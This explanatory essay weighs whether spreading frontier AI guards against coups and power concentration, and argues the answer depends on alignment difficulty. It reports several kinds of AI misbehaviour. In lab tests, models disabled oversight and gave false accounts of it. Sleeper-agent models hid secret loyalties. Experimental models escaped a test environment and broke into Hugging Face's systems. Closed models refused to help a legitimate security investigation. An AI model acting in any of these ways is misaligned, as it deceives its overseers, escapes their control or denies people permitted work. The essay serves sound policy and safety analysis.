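# Spreading frontier AI widely to prevent concentrated power, and how the case depends on alignment difficulty

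## What does spreading frontier AI mean, and what is it meant to prevent?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Few organisations can build them. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. Whoever controls such systems might use them to build a monopoly or take over a state. One proposed remedy is diffusion, the spread of frontier capability to more actors, so that rivals can check anyone who tries this.

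The case for spreading frontier AI assumes that AI systems do what the people running them want. If developers cannot reliably build such systems, each additional developer adds another chance that someone releases a system nobody controls, and spreading the technology could make the world more dangerous rather than safer.

### Three routes

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that turn an input into an output. A company can keep them on its own servers and give customers access through an app or a programming interface, or it can publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify a model with open weights, including by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that publication is irreversible, because hosting sites can delete a model but not the copies on other people's machines. The best open-weight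 models have so far matched the capabilities of the best closed models only after a lag, which the report estimated in February 2026 at under a year.

Public compute is computing power for AI that public bodies fund or run and make available to outside users, such as university groups or small firms. It lets them train and run models, whereas open weights give them a finished model.

The remaining route is for more companies, universities or states to train their own frontier models. Governments can encourage this with subsidies or competition law. Rich individuals can found a laboratory, which is roughly how OpenAI began.

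Here, a developer is an actor that trains frontier models or substantially retrains them. A holder is an actor that can run a frontier model as it chooses, whether or not it could have trained one. Someone who only chats with a closed model is neither, because the company that runs it can refuse their requests or close their account.

Releasing a model's weights openly gives many people a copy of the model but creates few new developers, according to an overview of open models by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Users who download a model avoid the expense of training it, but organisations that want to train their own still run short of computing power, data and staff, and many end up relying on whatever the large companies release. CSET judges that open weights alone do not guarantee a more balanced distribution of power.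 However, someone who retrains a downloaded model heavily enough becomes a developer, with a system whose behaviour the original company never tested.

"Open" had a different meaning in the older literature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) used it mainly for publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Publishing these makes anyone with enough hardware a potential developer, whereas anyone who downloads today's open weights holds a model whose expensive training is already done. The arguments of 2015 and 2016 therefore apply only partly to open weights, and more directly to policies that add developers.

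### Two dangers

Bostrom divided the long-term difficulty with advanced AI into two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to make sure the people and institutions that gain power from such systems use them for the common good.

Diffusion is meant to prevent a political problem, concentration of power, in which a few people can impose decisions on everyone else without effective checks. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI in place of the people whose help it would otherwise need. Both scenarios assume that AI systems follow instructions, because a would-be dictator would struggle to control an unreliable AI army.

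The control problem is about alignment, which means that an AI system pursues what its developer intends. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. People fear that misalignment could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this requires a system that is capable enough to undermine oversight, tends to use that capability, and has been deployed somewhere with the access to do damage. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think that the necessary capabilities will never arise or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time.

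Misuse of an obedient system is a different danger from a system that obeys no one. If a criminal tells a model to write malicious software and it does, the model has worked as instructed and the criminal is at fault. Police can look for the criminal, and defenders can patch the software the attack exploits. When a misaligned system escapes control, there may be no culprit to deter, and even a careful, public-spirited owner could have set it running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also puts misuse of open-weight models and loss of control under separate headings. The two dangers can overlap, since someone could order a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free, and so cause a loss of control through misuse.

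A coup carried out with AI is also misuse of an obedient system, on a very large scale. Diffusion is supposed to reduce misuse by the powerful, while accepting somewhat more misuse by criminals. Much of the public argument about open weights is about whether that tradeoff is a good one. Settling that argument would not be enough to show whether diffusion is wise, because it leaves out the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.

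### How the dispute began

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* also contains his June proposal for a new laboratory that would use AI for "individual empowerment", which he described as the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. From the start, the plan was both to add a developer and to spread the technology.

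OpenAI launched that December. Its website, as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), promised AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Musk's draft of three days earlier had proposed to spread the technology "as broadly as possible", without mentioning safety in that sentence.

Musk and Altman explained their reasons in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk said that some people favored many AIs and others a small number, and that many was probably better. Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that humanity keeps its bad actors in check because most people are good and together they outweigh the rest, and he thought many AIs would do the same. He considered it worse to have a single AI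 vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. Greg Brockman, another founder, gave the same argument to a magazine's fact checker in March 2016, but added that the agents would need to have about the same capabilities. He also said he would not claim to have all the answers.

Altman's reply does consider the control problem, since it mentions an AI that "goes off the rails". But he treated such an AI like Dr. Evil, as a rare bad actor that the well-behaved majority would restrain, which works if most AIs are well behaved.

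Alexander attacked this point. He thought Musk and Altman kept asking who would use a superhuman intelligence as if using it were the easy part. He imagined an elite in the 1920s that fears one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, so it invents a version anyone can build from Model T engine parts and sends the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but a small mistake in assembly blows up the hemisphere, and somebody makes that mistake within a week. Alexander wrote that if Dr. Evil could control the first superhuman intelligence, that would be cause for celebration, because it would mean that somebody could control it at all.

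He replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters who are racing each other. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any even race. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving her a lead. If she publishes her results as she goes, she loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral downloads the plans, runs them on his own supercomputer and skips the tests. The most careless developer in the world then sets the pace for everyone. Unlike the criminal in the ordinary misuse debate, Dr. Amoral need not be malicious for this to happen.

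Alexander's conclusion depended on how fast AI progresses and how easy it is to control. He granted that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if progress was slow and control was easy, since there would be many roughly equal systems and the remaining question would be who commands them. He feared a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to superhuman ability within weeks or months, combined with systems that resist correction. In that case, nobody would have time to share the technology before everyone lost control of events. He also considered a sudden jump to systems that stay obedient. In that case, he said, Dr. Evil would be a real worry after all, and publishing the research would give it to him.

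He said little about gradual progress combined with difficult control. He expected that a slow climb would probably let people adjust their AI systems until the systems cooperated. This is now the essay's most important gap. Progress since 2015 has been steep, but it has come one model after another over a decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the length of task AI agents can handle on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Control has not become easy in that time. The same report describes laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal at all costs, disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

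Alexander's treatment of the political danger is also thin. He argued that the government would break up a company that became too powerful, as it had threatened to do with Microsoft, and that rule by a technology executive would be bad but far better than extinction. He saw the government as the check on power and did not consider that a faction inside it might have the AI.

On 2 January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a link to the essay and asked for his counter-arguments, and Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading AI researcher, replied the same day without offering a counter-argument, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with overwhelming hardware to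 build unsafe AI. He concluded that it would make sense to become less open as the technology came closer. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share in the benefits, and that publishing everything was good for recruitment for the time being, to which Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI did become less open. After GPT-2 in 2019, it released no open-weight model until August 2025. When Musk sued over the company's change of course, OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's email as evidence that its mission had never implied open-sourcing human-level AI. It also explained that by 2017 it had realised it would need billions of dollars a year, largely for computing power. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI also had commercial motives for secrecy, so its retreat from openness is weak evidence about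 who was right in 2015. The email is more informative, because in it a founder privately conceded that the case for openness depended on how hard safe AI would be to build.

### What openness does to each danger

Bostrom examined the same trade-off in more detail. Openness gives everyone similar algorithms, so more developers end up close to the lead. He thought this would make the control problem harder to solve, mainly because a developer with rivals close behind cannot pause without risking being overtaken. He doubted that having many AIs restrain one another would make up for this, since systems built from one template might all contain the same flaw. This would be a correlated failure, in which several systems go wrong in the same way because they share a design, data or training method.

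He partly agreed with Musk on the political problem, because closer competition makes it less likely that one developer captures the benefits of AI. But once everyone has the algorithms, advantage comes from computing power and data. Computing power can be bought, so influence over the future would follow existing wealth more closely.

Openness might even help a small group to win. Bostrom illustrated this with a toy model, which he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose the decisive system requires several key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given one within some period. A team of ten then has about a 65 per cent chance for each idea. If one idea is missing, the team is 6.5 times as likely as the lone researcher to find it. If five are missing and everyone works in secret, the team is nearly 12,000 times as likely to find them all. Publishing the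 first four brings the team's advantage back down to 6.5 times. This effect matters only if the last obstacle is an insight and the necessary hardware is already available. At present, training costs favour large groups.

Bostrom also worried about a world of many independent powers where nobody can enforce a rule on all of them. The danger depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how hard it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. If engineering a destructive microbe becomes easy while protection stays hard, then the more actors have the means, the more likely it is that one of them releases it, by accident or in a war. This could happen even if every AI involved were perfectly obedient. Largely for reasons like this, Bostrom tentatively judged that the political effects of openness were also negative on balance for anyone aiming to minimise existential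 risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. Someone who puts more weight on who gets a say in the future could accept his whole analysis and still prefer openness.

None of these writers had a measure of how hard control would turn out to be, and their disagreement depends heavily on it. Alignment difficulty means how likely a developer who takes ordinary care is to produce a misaligned system, and how hard it is to lower that chance. If it is close to zero, extra developers add little danger of losing control, and the case for diffusion depends on weighing concentrated power against misuse. If it is high, they add a lot. Somewhere in between, whether diffusion lowers total risk may change, and that point need not be the same for open weights, public compute and new laboratories.

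## How could a small group use AI to take power, and would more holders stop it?

Coups have always needed people to seize the airport and the broadcaster, guard the arrested ministers and keep the government running afterward. Any of these people can refuse, leak the plan or stay home, so soldiers, officials and workers hold some power over even a dictator.

A few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup, if they could keep other units from intervening, so plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won. There have been 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, according to *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses data from the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. Few of these attempts were in established democracies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) attributes this to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions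 and expect their colleagues to do the same, so an officer who wants to stage a coup can't count on anyone to follow.

That report, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest account of how AI could make the followers unnecessary. It considers AI systems that outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Existing systems were far less capable than this in April 2025, but Forethought thought such systems plausible within five or ten years. It estimated that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies. A plotter with such a workforce would need to recruit fewer people, so fewer could reveal the plot. After the takeover, strikes and civil disobedience would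 also be much less effective, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could also dismiss the people who had helped.

All this seems to require AI that does what it is told, but Forethought notes that a leader might use systems that only appear obedient. The coup could then succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves. Only obvious misalignment would deter a sensible plotter.

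Forethought names three things that would raise the risk of a small group using AI to take power, and diffusion affects each differently. The three are AI workforces loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden inside AI systems, and exclusive access to the most useful capabilities.

### Workforces loyal to one leader

Suppose a country fears a war and buys robots to replace some of its soldiers. The head of state is commander-in-chief and wants the robots to obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Some years later, the head of state gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out. Forethought thinks this scenario is worryingly plausible. It doesn't require anyone to have been planning a coup when the army bought the robots.

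Something similar could happen without weapons. A president who replaces civil servants with obedient AI removes the people who might have delayed an improper order or told a journalist about it. Governments also leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent for every minor offence. Political scientists use the term "backsliding" for the gradual removal of checks on an elected leader, which in extreme cases ends with the leader dissolving the legislature.

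Spreading AI widely can help somewhat against democratic backsliding. As long as the leader still has to win elections and court cases, opposition parties, journalists and lawyers benefit from having AI as good as the government's. It helps much less once armed machines will follow illegal orders, because even an excellent model doesn't give citizens the physical force to resist them.

Open weights could make this problem worse. Forethought counts contracts among the sturdier safeguards, because a government cannot rewrite a company's terms of service on its own. The company can also train its models to refuse unlawful orders. But a government that can download a comparable model and retrain it doesn't need the company's consent. How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones, and on whether the government could have forced the company to comply anyway.

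The more direct remedy is to divide command. Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several human officers, each in charge of a small group of machines, or large groups could need approval from several people before moving. It also suggests a hard-coded off-switch and, more tentatively, a ban on autonomous weapons firing on citizens at home. None of these measures requires more people to hold frontier AI. Forethought also wants armies to buy from several suppliers, to guard against a treacherous one, but having more developers would not check a president if all their drones obeyed him.

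### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that runs it but works for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading developer, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also try to instill such a loyalty.

The executive would first replace human researchers with AI systems that take orders from him. He would have them make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model would help build its successors and pass the loyalty on. After a few generations, armies and ministries might be running systems descended from it. Inspecting these systems at purchase could be too late, because by then they might be good at passing inspections.

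There is some evidence that hidden behaviour of this kind is possible. Forethought points to "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to conceal a goal until they could act on it. In the best-known experiment, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, the behaviour survived safety training. But Forethought wrote in 2025 that an executive would find it very difficult to give a prominent model a subtle loyalty without his own staff noticing, because the known forms of deception were crude and the work would have involved too many people. The second obstacle weakens as AI takes over the programming and fewer people are needed.

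More copies don't solve this problem, because every copy contains whatever the developer built in. If a compromised model's weights were published and a million people downloaded them, the executive would have a million agents instead of a few thousand. The opposition party and the newspapers might rely on the same model as the ministry they watch.

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders examine them without permission, which helps if they know what to look for. Forethought wants auditors to have much more than the weights, including the training data, the code and a record of who changed it, because a hidden loyalty may be easier to find in the process that created it. Open-weight releases usually leave most of this out. Auditors also need AI that isn't far behind the developer's, or the loyalty may be hidden too well for them to detect. Forethought doesn't assume that concealment will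 stay ahead in the long run, since detection will improve too.

An independently trained model is more useful for detecting hidden loyalties than another copy of the same model. A second developer's systems can review the first developer's code and monitor its models, and there is no reason for them to share the same hidden loyalty. If one project were far ahead, nobody else would be competent to audit it, and its audits of itself would rely on AI systems that might be compromised.

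More holders add protection only if their AI was developed independently. Forethought notes that an army could buy from several manufacturers and gain no protection if they had all designed their weapons with AI from the same project. A national laboratory that started from a company's downloaded weights would have the same problem if it offered to check that company's products. Most definitions would count the laboratory as a new developer, but for this purpose its AI is closer to another copy of the company's.

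### Exclusive access

The case for diffusion is strongest when the threat is exclusive access. Forethought argues that if everyone had the capabilities that help with seizing power, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. The danger comes from a large gap in capabilities between a few people and everyone else.

In one of its scenarios, a company automates its own research, pulls far ahead of its rivals and then automates much of the economy, building factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture tiny drones and uses them against military and government leaders. Building an army used to be slow and conspicuous, and it needed thousands of workers who might report it. In another scenario, a president and a few senior officials keep the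 best hacking systems to themselves, and the president uses them to take over the army's robots. The hack could work on many robots at once if they shared the same flaws, perhaps because AI from a single project had designed them all.

The details may be far-fetched, but both stories depend on nobody else having AI good enough to detect or resist the plan. Such a gap in capability can arise between developers or within a single developer.

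Rising costs reduce the number of developers that can compete. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research might also get far ahead of the others, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Diffusion works directly against this concentration, because if five developers are roughly level, none can count on being the only one with superhuman AI hackers.

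Inside a developer, the person in charge could gain access to AI capabilities that everyone else lacks. Many employees can now use models with few safeguards, and the public gets restricted versions some months later. Forethought expects that as capabilities become more dangerous, companies will deny most staff access to the riskiest ones, while a chief executive could demand an exemption. The researchers who needed access for their work might no longer have jobs. A government official with authority over the project could gain the same access as the chief executive.

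Adding developers does nothing about this directly. With five companies instead of one, each might still have a single person at the top with private access to the best systems. That is probably still safer than one such company, since the other four would have reasons to resist a takeover. But Forethought thinks the risk remains serious even with several equally capable companies, and a head of state with emergency powers might take control of all five. Open weights don't close the gap between insiders and the public either, because the public gets each model after the company does. If AI is accelerating research, a delay of a few months could mean an enormous difference in ability.

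Forethought's proposal is much narrower than giving everyone every capability. It would make strategic advice and general intellectual work public wherever possible. Employees and auditors would share access to AI research capabilities, so that no executive could give AI systems loyalties that nobody else could detect. Hacking capabilities would go first to the people who secure critical systems. Military capabilities would not be spread widely, and several government bodies would oversee them. Where a capability is too dangerous to publish, the proposal would give the same access to a project's executives, its board, many of its employees, outside auditors, the head of state and legislators from all parties.

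The reasoning seems to be that moving from one holder to several independent ones provides most of the protection. Going from several to everyone adds less protection against a coup and also gives terrorists and hostile states the capability. Forethought mentions in passing that even with several holders, sharing a model may achieve little if a few people control the computing power needed to get the best results from it.

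Anthropic tried something like staged access in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and let selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use it to repair their systems first. This gave defenders a head start, but it also meant that one private company decided which defenders got access.

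### Could diffusion make coups easier?

If AI lets ten people do the work of a thousand, spreading AI gives that power to every group of ten. While only a few executives, presidents and generals have it, the list of people to watch is short, but wide diffusion would add any clique of colonels. Such a group could take power without being stronger than the state. It might only need to cut communications or feed commanders false reports for a few hours, at a moment such as a disputed election.

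The defenders would have AI too, which is roughly the reply Sam Altman gave in 2015, but equal access might not produce equal results. The plotters choose when to act and need only one way in, while the defenders have to protect everything. But governments generally have more computing power and more people, and they may get new systems first. Here too the outcome depends on the offence–defence balance, and nobody knows what that will be.

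The objection also has to account for who can stage a coup. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* quotes a definition of a coup as an illegal and overt attempt to seize executive authority that originates inside the regime. An outsider who attacks the power grid is instead a terrorist or a rebel, and has no obvious way to govern the country afterwards. Needing a smaller coalition most helps people who are already near power but short of followers, such as a security chief whose officers would refuse to take part. They may have access to good AI through their jobs, but open weights would let them use it without anyone keeping logs or any company being able to refuse.

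So diffusion might lead to more coup attempts but make each one less likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of countries has 100 coup attempts and half succeed. If diffusion raised the number of attempts to 160 and cut the success rate to a quarter, successful coups would fall from 50 to 40, but failed coups would rise from 50 to 120.

### What happened when rulers split their armed forces

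Nobody has data on coups with advanced AI. The closest evidence is research on counterbalancing, in which a ruler divides armed force between the army and rival forces, such as a presidential guard, a militia or a militarised police force, so that the army can't act alone. The political scientist Erica De Bruin explains in *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a 2020 Hamilton College interview, that these rival forces report to the regime separately from the army and have access to the places that plotters need to capture.

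Many earlier studies of counterbalancing looked at rulers who had used it and survived, which makes it hard to tell whether it saved them. De Bruin also included cases where it failed. Her *Mapping coercive institutions* (2021) describes a dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, which records who commands each force, who staffs it, and how it is equipped and deployed. She compiled it from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021).

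*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) used cross-national data and sixteen case studies and found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with other security forces. But these rulers don't face fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new security force.

Rival forces could make a coup fail in two ways. They might make it harder to organise, since commanders of separate forces seldom meet and can't easily agree on a plan in advance. Or they might fight back, because they expect a new regime to disband or demote them. De Bruin looked for both in the sixteen cases, twelve failed coups and four successful ones, and found that resistance mattered much more. This gives some support to the argument for diffusion, which is that rivals with something to lose will resist anyone who tries to take over.

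The rise in attempts is harder to interpret. De Bruin argues that a new force angers the army and so provokes a coup. But a ruler who already fears a coup is also more likely to set up a new force, and The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin could not rule out this explanation. The kind of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services raise the risk of an attempt in the following year, while presidential guards and militarised police show no statistically significant effect. Her case studies only partly fit this pattern. The leaders of Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and survived, and Mali's leader created a militia and fell, but Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah created a presidential guard and also fell.

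Other researchers disagree with De Bruin about whether counterbalancing deters coup attempts. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, concluded from a global sample that it does, but his result depends on how he measured counterbalancing. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, reports that a large paramilitary relative to the regular army was accompanied by fewer attempts and fewer successes, while the number of effective military organisations made no difference to either.

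Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, found that dividing the armed forces lowered the risk of a coup attempt until there were about two equally strong organisations, and that dividing them further raised it again. They expected the same pattern for the success of coups but did not find strong support for it.

| Study | Period | Coup attempts | Success of attempts |
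|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | 1960–2010 | No fewer overall; more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force | Lower |
| Powell, size of paramilitary relative to army | 1961–2000 | Fewer | Lower |
| Powell, number of effective military organisations | 1961–2000 | No effect | No effect |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | 1975–1999 | Fewest with about two equally strong organisations | No strong support for an effect |

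These results are too inconsistent to establish a general rule. Jin, in *Coup-proofing* (2024), thinks the inconsistency comes partly from differences in the forces and data that researchers have used, and proposes a combined measure. Gutmann, of the University of Hamburg, wrote in a short review of De Bruin's book that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He also wanted to see whether her result on coup success would hold with other measures. The evidence that rival forces help defeat coups is therefore promising but not secure, and the evidence that they deter plotters is weaker.

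Deterrence matters a good deal to Forethought, which hopes that many leaders will try to seize power only if they happen to see an easy chance. De Bruin's evidence suggests that people keep trying to seize power even after success has become less likely, though Powell's results are more encouraging.

Failed coups are also dangerous. *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (De Bruin, 2016) reports that about a quarter of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup. Most coup attempts don't lead to war, but war is more likely when there is an armed rival. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but a coup there in 1965 turned into a civil war. Because of this risk, the 120 failed coups in the invented example look less like a success.

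### How far the comparison carries

The rival forces in these studies had guns, a separate chain of command and barracks near the capital. A university with an open-weight model has none of these. If rival forces defeat coups mainly by resisting them, it matters whether a new holder of AI could resist one. A second supplier of military AI might be able to, and so might a legislature with its own experts and access to frontier systems. Thousands of people with a downloaded model would first have to use it to build an organised opposition. The research therefore supports dividing control over force among a few independent bodies better than it supports giving AI to everyone. Böhmelt and Pilster's curve is also a reason not to assume that risk keeps falling as the number of rivals grows, though it doesn't show that the world should have exactly two AI developers.

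A larger problem is that counterbalancing protects the ruler. The presidential guard answers to the president, so it does little to stop a president who is seizing power himself. De Bruin told Duck of Minerva that her book covers traditional military coups, not self-coups, in which a leader illegally extends his own power. Heads of state are among the people Forethought most suspects might use AI to seize power, but this research offers little insight into the danger of a leader with an obedient AI workforce.

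De Bruin's book also deals with countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States, and Jin's sample excludes long-standing democracies. For now, that is a good reason not to apply the results to the countries where companies build frontier AI. That reason may weaken, because a norm against coups depends on soldiers and officials who would refuse to take part. If machines replace them, an old democracy might lose some of the protection that now sets it apart.

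Such countries may also be the slowest to take precautions. Dividing an army weakens it, because units that don't train or talk together can't coordinate in battle. Rulers accept this weakness mainly when they fear a coup. Sudduth describes a comparison between Saddam Hussein's Iraq, where fear of a coup led to purges and parallel forces, and North Vietnam, whose leaders felt safe and loosened their control over the army. A government that sees great danger from a foreign rival and none from a coup will probably want one military AI system that works well rather than three that check each other.

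A rival force resists a coup because its soldiers have careers and lives to protect, and a plotter would have to win over many of them. Obedient AI systems have no such interests, so whether they resist depends on the few people who command them, and a few people are easier to bribe, threaten or arrest.

Coup attempts increase after a ruler creates a new force, and something similar may happen with AI. An army that sees a rival being built up has a reason to strike while it is still the strongest. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) treats this retaliation as a serious risk for any dictator who divides his forces, and draws on earlier findings that timing is essential. A developer or faction with a temporary lead in AI could be in the army's position. If it knows that others will have the same capabilities within a year, it has only that long to use them alone. No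 study has tested whether anyone would reason this way about AI, but the parallel suggests that diffusion is safest before anyone has a decisive lead, and that announcing it afterwards could prompt an attempt.

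## How much power does an open-weight model give those who download it?

People who download a model's weights gain, first of all, independence from its developer.

Users of a closed model can lose access without warning. In 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and required a licence before any foreign national could use them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled Fable 5 worldwide, according to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*. Nobody can disable a model this way once people have it on their own machines. This matters because a government or company that wanted to abuse its power could begin by cutting off its opponents' AI.

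Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer update the model's filters or monitor how people use it, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. People who download the model can remove its refusals without the developer knowing.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, needed this freedom in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into its systems. The attack came from experimental OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). Leading closed models would not assist with the investigation because their safety filters wrongly flagged it as hacking. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 log entries, according to Stratechery's *Who's Afraid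 of Chinese Models?*

People who download a model can also inspect it, but an auditor looking for a secret loyalty would want the training data as well. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included full information about its training data.

The law may still restrict what people do with a model they have downloaded. Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published it in July 2026. Willison (2026) reports that its licence requires any business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot could sue a company that ignored this requirement, but it couldn't switch off the company's copy. The licence would probably matter little to people plotting a coup or resisting one.

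### Using a model and improving it

Scott Alexander attacked OpenAI's plans for openness in 2015 but had become neutral about open weights by 2026. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he explains that he and other critics had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with the model could act as their own frontier laboratory. Instead, progress turned out to depend on enormous amounts of computing power, so people who download a model can use it but not improve on it.

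Fine-tuning can make an open-weight model better at a particular job, and a good model can help to train another one, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. According to Stratechery, the American company Thinking Machines relied on Chinese open-weight models to start part of its own model's training. But Thinking Machines already had researchers and a lot of computing power, which downloading a model doesn't provide.

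Konwinski (2026) writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars in total and that universities are essentially shut out, a problem that public computing programmes try to address. Even the companies that publish the best open models have much less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an earlier model. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is eleven times higher.

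People who download an open-weight model depend on someone else to make and publish the next one. Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its best models earlier in 2026, then announced in July that it would resume. Stratechery suspects that this had something to do with a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source. If so, a change in the Chinese government's position could end the supply of many of the best open models.

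*Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that open models will last only if someone finds economic value in training them. Companies used to benefit when outsiders built software around their models, but most of that software now works with any model, open or closed. Nvidia has a better reason to pay for open models, because they give people something to run on its chips. If publication stopped, people would keep the models they had already downloaded, but a model that was four months behind the frontier would be sixteen months behind a year later.

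### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four months on average. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

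Epoch's test is lenient towards open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled data. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the comparisons. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months.

In September 2026, Mozilla used a different method and estimated a similar lag of about 4.4 months. It used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best closed models, this length grows by a factor of 1.74 in 4.4 months. So if the best open model could manage an eight-hour task, the best closed model could manage one of about fourteen hours.

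Mozilla also found that the task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This projection is unreliable because Mozilla's calculation simplifies METR's method, and developers who have been copying others may slow down when they have nobody left to copy.

The gap in scores between open and closed models changes quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that on 17 June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the closed model Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several hard benchmarks. By 1 September, after the release of Kimi K3, Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader. On Epoch's index it was five points behind, compared with an average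 of eight earlier in the year. Mozilla notes that the gap resets with each release cycle, so open models look best just after one of their own big releases.

The capability gap between open and closed models can be large even when the lag is short. The lag measures how long ago a closed developer was at the same level. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then Fable 5 was nine points ahead. An open developer could take much longer than the lag to reach the current frontier.

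Tests of particular skills mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills (October 2026) and about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly (September). The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, in an analysis Semafor reported in August. Hacking skill matters more here than an overall average, because it could help someone take over an army's robots or prevent such a takeover.

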